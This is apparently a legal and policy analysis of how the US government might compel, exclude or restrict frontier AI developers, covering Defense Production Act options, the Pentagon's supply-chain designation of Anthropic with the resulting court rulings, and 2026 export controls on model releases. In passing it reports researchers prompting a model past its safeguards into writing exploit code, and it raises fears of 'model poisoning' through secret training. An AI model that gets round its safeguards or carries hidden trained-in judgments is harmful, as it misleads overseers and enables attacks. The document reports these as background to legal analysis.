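Bullock thinks neither side has "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government. That reading of the text seems right, but courts have interpreted it so rarely that any prediction is shaky. A judge troubled by the breadth of the power could decide that "conditions" covers only who gets a scarce supply and when, and does not let the government rewrite a seller's policy on surveillance.

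Even a complete victory would leave the model's trained refusals in place.

### A model retrained to drop its refusals

The Pentagon would have to order new work to remove those refusals. The statutory text that best supports such an order is the DPA's definition of "services", which includes the development of a "critical technology item". The government could describe retraining as a development service. It could also argue that developers already adapt models for government customers. In 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material, so a less restricted model would not be entirely new to its business.

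The developer is still in a much better position to refuse retraining than to refuse new contract terms. A model whose weights have been changed to alter its behavior looks more like a new product than the same model under a new contract does. The regulation lets a company refuse "a service not performed", and a developer that has never trained a model to help with mass surveillance can say that it does not perform that service. The statute also excludes employment contracts from the orders the president may impose, so an order could bind the company but could not stop an engineer who objected to the work from resigning.

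The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write custom software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order because the FBI wanted an "authority that Congress chose not to confer". In the better-known California case, another magistrate judge ordered Apple to help, but the FBI found a different way into the phone and dropped the matter before any higher court could rule.

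The comparison is imperfect because the DPA explicitly gives the president power to compel production, whereas the All Writs Act fills gaps in procedure. The government would therefore start from a stronger legal position than the FBI did. The New York ruling also does not bind other courts, because it came from a magistrate judge. Rozenshtein still thinks courts might balk at forcing a company to build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

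Retraining also raises a constitutional objection. The First Amendment generally prohibits compelled speech, in which the government forces people to express views they reject. A developer could argue that deciding what its model will and will not say is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's decision about what to print. On this view, an order to train a model to assist with mass surveillance would force the company to express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that platforms can engage in protected expression when they use algorithms to select and arrange posts, but several justices questioned how far this principle extends.

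The government would probably answer that it is buying a tool. A model that sorts intercepted messages on a classified network has no public audience, and nobody who uses it there would take its output for the developer's opinion. This argument is stronger for a military system than for a public chatbot. But training a model often involves writing out in detail how it should reason about right and wrong, and it is hard to argue that an order to rewrite that material has nothing to do with expression. No court has settled the question.

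If a court did treat retraining as speech, it would probably ask whether the government had a less intrusive way to get what it needed. If a competitor were willing to supply a comparable model, that would then weaken the government's legal case as well as make the order less necessary.

### Delivery of the weights

The last demand is for a copy of the weights that the Pentagon could run, copy and modify without the developer. The government could then try to remove the refusals itself instead of forcing the developer to retrain the model. Because the developer would not have to train anything, it would have a weaker claim of compelled speech.

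The government would again rely on the power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The DPA defines materials broadly, including products, components and the "technical information" that goes with their use. The government would argue that it is demanding an item that already exists, the model's weights. It might add that copies of the model already run on classified networks, so delivery would only change who controls the file.

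But the developer sells access to the model and does not supply the weights for customers to use as they like, so it could invoke the exception for "an item not supplied". This argument would be much weaker if the developer already licensed its weights to selected customers.

The DPA's history also helps the developer. The original law had a title that let the government requisition property, meaning take it for public use. Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with the powers over prices, wages, labor disputes and credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A court could reasonably conclude that the surviving titles let the government buy and direct a company's output, but that taking the company's central asset requires a power Congress deliberately gave up. The government's best reply is that it would be ordering the model and paying for it, not requisitioning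 it.

Compensating the developer would also be a problem. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. This might not prevent a transfer, but a developer could claim a very large sum because its whole business depends on the model, and Congress would have to appropriate the money.

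The demand for the weights is therefore probably harder to defend under the DPA than the demand for new contract terms. It is less clear whether it is also harder to defend than forced retraining. Retraining raises the free speech objection and looks more obviously like a new product, but delivering the weights seems closer to the requisition power that Congress let lapse.

### The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110

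Before 2026, the main use of the DPA on AI developers was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Section 4.2 required companies to report their training of powerful models, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. Biden relied on the information power in Title VII, which lets the president obtain from "any person" the information he considers necessary to enforce or administer the DPA. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

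The episode makes it harder for a developer to argue that the DPA has nothing to do with AI, but it is otherwise a weak precedent for compelled supply. A company that files a report still decides what to build, whom to sell it to and on what terms, whereas a Title I order takes some of those decisions away. The reporting order also required information about the weights, not the weights themselves. A government might try to call the weights "information" and demand them under Title VII, but that power exists to help officials administer the DPA, and using it to acquire a working product would strain its purpose. Title VII also requires the government to keep most of what it collects confidential, which suits a report much better than software meant for thousands of soldiers.

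Biden's reporting rule is a politically awkward precedent for the Trump administration. Republicans condemned the rule as overreach, and Rozenshtein considers a Title I order far more coercive.

### Using the DPA as a threat

An official can benefit from the DPA without winning any of these arguments, as long as the developer worries that it might lose. Baker writes that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". The DPA's vagueness makes it hard to defend in court, but it also helps officials negotiate, since neither side can be sure what a judge would do.

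A threat also involves little effort or risk for the government. To issue an order, the government has to specify exactly what it wants and defend that demand in court, where a defeat would weaken its position with every other developer. Until it does, a judge has no order to review, but the threat alone immediately worries the company's investors, customers and staff. The company must weigh the consequences of giving in against a long legal fight with a major customer that can also hurt it in other ways.

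This kind of pressure should work best on an isolated company. By February 2026 other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Anthropic still refused, and the government excluded it instead of ordering it to supply the model. One case is not enough to judge how effective such threats are, particularly since companies that quietly give in leave no public record.

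The Pentagon also weakened its threat to compel access by threatening to label the company a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that it is difficult to call a company a supply chain risk while claiming that its technology is so essential that the government must compel access to it. A developer's lawyers would surely cite both claims in court.

### The law's status in December 2026

The compulsory powers in Title I are temporary. Congress has renewed parts of the DPA at least 53 times since 1950 and has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. A few provisions survive a lapse, including the protection from damages claims, but the power to issue priority and allocation orders does not.

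The DPA was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending law that took effect in early September extended it to December 11. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Without another extension, the government will lose its power to compel supply under Title I on December 11, although Congress has usually restored the DPA after a lapse.

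Congress has been discussing a longer renewal all year. In April, the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 to approve the DPA Modernization Act, which would keep the DPA in force until September 2031. In June, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Hill, 2026) proposed a similar extension through the annual defense bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a Senate version of the DPA Modernization Act by mid-August.

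That bill would also narrow Title I by letting the president use the priority power only to deal with a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This might rule out using the power merely to settle a contract dispute with a developer, but the restriction is weaker than it looks because the president declares national emergencies. Another proposal, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, would limit government control of the civilian distribution of a material to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

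The Modernization Act would do little about AI specifically. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to analyze how AI, among other fields, affects national defense. The Act would leave open two questions that Congress could settle in a few sentences: whether a model without its usage restrictions is a new product, and whether the government may order a company to retrain a model.

In September 2026, after Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for more government oversight of AI, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Four days later, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported his view that the DPA and existing national security laws already let the government rein in AI threats. Experts warned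 in the same article that nobody has tested these laws against frontier models.

The powers in Title I are also poorly suited to the danger Trump was discussing. Congress designed them to get more of something to the government faster, not to keep a dangerous model away from the public. To use the allocation power for that purpose, the president would apparently have to find that the model is a "scarce and critical material", even though the worry is that too many people could have it.

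## Excluding a developer that refuses terms: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. It shut the company out of military work instead, and two courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal. Exclusion does not force a developer to hand over a model, so it can only work by making refusal damaging enough that this developer, or the next one, gives in.

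### From contract to ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and were happy with it for a long time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government's records contain no sign that any official considered the company a supply chain risk before March 2026.

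The disagreement began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From early December, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language, politely and in some detail.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating position a general rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to department policy.

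The argument then became public. Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and news reports quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The two men met on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or might use the DPA to compel supply. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

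### The exclusion

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

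The government also threatened to compel Anthropic's help while excluding it as a supplier. Hegseth said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out.

Civilian agencies began complying within hours, but the paperwork for the Pentagon's own action came later. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On March 4 Anthropic received two letters because the Pentagon was relying on two statutes, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within two days of the letters, the Pentagon's chief information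 officer ordered Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

### The two statutes

The statutes are section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and its wording is broader.

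| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | The same, plus data extraction, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
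| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which an urgent national security interest can delay |
| Where Anthropic's challenge went | Federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review these actions |
| Result | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no milder measure would reasonably be enough. Section 3252 lets the government bar a contractor without first following its usual procedures, and relies on internal checks instead. The secretary must consult procurement officials and tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not be enough. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

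### How a ban on one supplier reaches others

If the Pentagon stops buying from a developer, the developer loses one customer. A designation also bars the Pentagon's contractors from using the developer's product in the work the designation covers. The chief information officer's order applied the ban to all contracts with defense companies and required officials to write it into current and future ones. A contractor that has built Claude into software for the military must find and replace every use of it. Trade associations told the district court that their members had terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance".

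The legal ban is narrower than the one Hegseth announced in his post, which covered all commerce with Anthropic. Taken literally, his ban would have stopped any cloud company with a Pentagon contract from renting Anthropic the computers that run Claude. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized his ban. Section 3252 covers technology that goes into national security systems, and its regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally while doing a job. In April MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the surviving label as a ban on using Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

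But an order can do damage before a court reviews it. Law firms warned defense contractors to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract that had nothing to do with the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These are the company's own figures, from a lawsuit in which it had to prove harm, but the government did not rebut them.

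Because of this reach, exclusion can put far more pressure on a developer than losing a $200 million agreement would. The harm is also hard to confine to the developer, because exclusion burdens contractors who had no part in the dispute and the Pentagon, which has to replace a model its secretary had just praised.

### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's answers

In Michael's assessment, an ordinary negotiation had turned into a threat. By his account, Anthropic insisted on terms that limited the military beyond what the law required, and asked for a role in approving operations. He said it then used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he said, its leaders questioned how the military was using Claude during an active operation.

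Michael based the last complaint on a remark by an Anthropic executive to a Pentagon software contractor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record connect the remark to the January 3 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude. Michael has not identified anything Anthropic did to interfere with the operation.

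A commander might still reasonably worry about a supplier who asks such questions in wartime. Whether that worry amounts to a security risk depends on what the supplier could do, and the Pentagon changed its argument on this point. In a sworn statement on March 17, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it. A week later, in his second statement, Michael left out the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were calling the danger "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a future version.

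The revised argument is better than the original, because the Pentagon will want newer models and a developer has most control over a model while training it. Anthropic answered that nobody can patch Claude like ordinary software. Each new version is a completely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Tests cannot try every possible input, so they cannot entirely rule out a hidden flaw in any developer's model. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI, but Anthropic differed from other developers because officials no longer trusted it.

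### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, had provisionally blocked the measures in March. In her final ruling on August 27, she held that distrust of this kind was not enough to justify them under section 3252. She found that Congress aimed that law at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She added that a vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States because it asks probing questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

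She also found that the Pentagon had skipped internal checks required by the law. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters, which did not discuss milder measures. The under secretary for intelligence never assessed the risk. Michael assessed it instead, although he was also the Pentagon's negotiator and so had an interest in the result.

Lin's broadest finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. In such cases a company must show that protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Its lawyers argued that a company that silently refused the clause would have posed the same risk.

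Lin did not believe the claim that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The company's restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone, and talk of such a risk began only after newspapers reported the dispute. Michael's assessment listed the company's conduct in the press as a reason the risk had grown. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media a day after Amodei's public refusal, before anyone had written the required findings.

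Lin also pointed to a court filing in which the government said it feared tampering "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the clause. This inference is weaker than her others, because Hegseth's ultimatum clearly implied that accepting would end the matter.

On due process, Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without hearing from it first. Officials may skip this step in an emergency, but the Pentagon had not shown that there was one. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". That decision required the government to give a company notice and a chance to reply before labeling it a security risk, unless the government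 could show a particular need for speed.

Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company and choose another vendor.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In April, the appeals judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case was pending. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI technology during a war. On September 25, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

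The case depended on the meaning of two verbs in the statute's definition of risk, which includes the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, recounts in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model so as to deny a function. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

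He found that the facts amply supported the designation. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and gave it little weight. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The difference shows how much more the appeals judges deferred to the Pentagon than Lin did.

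The majority was also not persuaded by Anthropic's assurance that it had no kill switch, because the company shapes each new version in training and the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". It thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than use milder measures that would require examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. This argument addresses a real difficulty, since refusing to buy a product does not by itself keep it out of contractors' work. But Lin had noted that ordinary procurement rules already have ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

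The two courts also disagreed about notice. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19 and, after considering the company's reply, stood by its decision on June 3. The majority held that any earlier failure to give notice was therefore harmless, and that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear from the company afterward. Anthropic had pointed out, when it asked the court to suspend the designation, that the Pentagon was banning other contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. There may still have been an emergency, since the military could not replace Claude overnight, but the phase-out makes it harder to see why the Pentagon could not have given the company a few days to respond.

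On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more AI regulation.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson read the same definition and came to the opposite conclusion. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she thought it should be read in light of those terms. In her view, the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

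She also said that, under the ruling, whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

Her reading fits the purpose of a supply chain law better. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. The majority mentions that Claude will not help make biological or nuclear weapons, and under its definition that refusal would apparently count as a supply chain risk too. The official must still find that exclusion is necessary, but the definition would not distinguish a saboteur from a company with a safety policy. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest that it had other threats in mind.

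The majority's best answer is the text of the statute. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after writing "an adversary" in section 3252, and judges normally assume that a change of wording is deliberate. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, against fifteen for Anthropic, argues that a vendor's veto is risky whatever the vendor's motives. The majority can also draw on that argument, but it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to class the vendor with saboteurs.

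### Where the rulings conflict

The two decisions are compatible in how they read the statutes, because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging the same events and much the same explanation from Michael. They were partly considering different speech. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its general advocacy of AI regulation, and there is little evidence that it did. Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms, which Michael had expressly held against it. Given Hegseth's January memorandum, a company that refused the terms without criticizing them publicly would probably also have lost its contract, but it is much less clear that the Pentagon would have called it a national security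 risk.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case en banc, before its full bench instead of three judges. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction. The petition was still pending in November, and the designation remains in force while the court considers it.

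In California, the government had appealed Lin's provisional March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin on free speech, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the question.

### Contract terms on rights of use

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" departs from how the government usually buys commercial software. Federal purchasing rules generally require agencies to accept the license that other customers get, provided it complies with federal law and meets the government's needs. Normally, the government gets "unlimited rights" only to software developed with public money. Those rights let it use the software for any purpose and share it with others. Private investors paid for the frontier models, so under the usual rules a developer's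 restrictions would be the starting point for negotiation.

Hegseth's memorandum reverses the default, but only on what a model may be used for. An "any lawful use" clause does not by itself give the Pentagon a copy of the weights or stop a developer from leaving when the contract ends. Trump's June memorandum addressed part of that gap by barring suppliers from blocking or degrading military AI without approval. An irrevocable license would be one way to carry out that rule. Under such a license, the developer could not withdraw permission to use a model it had already delivered, though it could still decline to sell the next one.

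Signing such a clause does not necessarily protect a developer either. The D.C. Circuit counted the refusals trained into Claude as part of the risk, and a new contract would not remove them. On the majority's reasoning, a company that accepts all lawful uses could still be excluded if the model it delivers refuses some of them.

### What a government may now do to a supplier that refuses

Both courts agree that an agency may decline to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets the head of an agency bar the company from the agency's contracts, and from subcontractors' work on them, because the company limits what its product will do. The official needs no evidence of hostility and, in urgent cases, may hear the company's side after imposing the bar.

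This power extends beyond the Pentagon and AI. Congress sent all challenges under section 4713 to the D.C. Circuit, so the ruling governs every such case unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. Other courts need not follow Lin's reading of section 3252, because it is a trial judge's decision. An official who wants to exclude an uncooperative developer will therefore presumably choose section 4713.

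No court has accepted that the government may order its contractors to stop all business with a company, and the government no longer defends the idea. But Lin noted that the Pentagon has broad discretion over which contractors it hires, so it could quietly favor those that avoid the excluded company. Such favoritism would be hard to prove and even harder to challenge.

The First Amendment also remains a risk for the government, mostly when officials are careless. Lin relied heavily on angry posts and on a risk assessment that contained complaints about press coverage. If an official cited only the refused contract term and gave the company a week to respond before acting, a court would have much less evidence of retaliation.

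## Government control over the release of models

Under release control, the state decides who may receive a model, without having to own the developer or order it to supply anything. This can restrict sales to customers outside government, which a developer excluded from government work can still make. The Trump administration controlled releases twice in June 2026, through a legal order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. Both followed an executive order that described the government's role in releases as voluntary.

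### The June 2026 executive order

Most of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, is about defending government networks. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design classified cyber tests and a voluntary framework for giving officials early access to new models. The NSA's director decides which models are covered.

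Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model early to "trusted partners", and work with them to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The order also calls for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and use, so early access apparently does not let an agency use a model however it likes.

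Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from basing such a requirement on section 3, but not on other laws, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact. The Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

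Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong protections against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defense.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it now needed a license to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

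Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad. The method is also quick. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that, unlike license applications, these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) reported that no other agency formally reviewed Lutnick's letter.

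### The disputed legal basis

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines in detail. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

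It is unclear whether export law covers an AI model. A Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, applied to model weights. Lutnick treated the model itself as controlled "technology", which Commerce had never done. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. When a customer abroad queries Fable 5, the weights stay on the servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give Commerce power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce does not yet have that power. That inference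 is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a law only to settle a doubt about existing law.

The order's scope is the hardest part to defend. The regulation on military intelligence applies only to specific countries, but the license requirement covered every foreigner, regardless of purpose. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the requirement. Commerce withdrew it after 18 days, so a court probably had little left to decide.

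### The reason for the order

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. He did not explain what had raised that risk three days after the release. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards.

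That evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If Anthropic is right, the order withheld from Chinese intelligence a capability that a Chinese model already had.

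Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. The government can also reply that it was worried about more than one report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. If Amazon's researchers found a small gap in those safeguards within days, a foreign intelligence service might find a bigger one. But Anthropic says government testers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, and officials have not published their own assessment. Kessler said only that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks.

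A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this early access did not prevent the dispute. Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out a company it had already designated a supply chain risk. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that suspicion somewhat, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

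### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, and the company restored access to both on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend staff to government testers, set aside computing power for them, and share its threat reports before publication.

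Anthropic presented these promises as a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing, and it might have made some of them anyway. But it announced them on the day the controls ended, and the executive order had asked developers to voluntarily provide much of what Anthropic offered.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and the next day about 20 companies got access. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

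OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said it was the best route to a broad release within weeks. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the company's "critical" level of cyber risk, though it conceded that such thresholds can miss some dangers.

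### Licensing in practice

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the new arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The events of June support this description. Officials decided which customers could have GPT-5.6, and for 18 days Anthropic needed an actual license. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That answer gives developers good reason to ask before they release anything.

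The administration denies that it is licensing models. It can cite section 3(c) of the order and OpenAI's description of its cooperation as voluntary. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

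The administration is right that no general rule requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. But the threat of a letter like Lutnick's makes it risky to release one without asking, and in some ways developers are worse off than they would be under an open licensing law, which would normally tell them which models need approval, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a transparent process set out in law.

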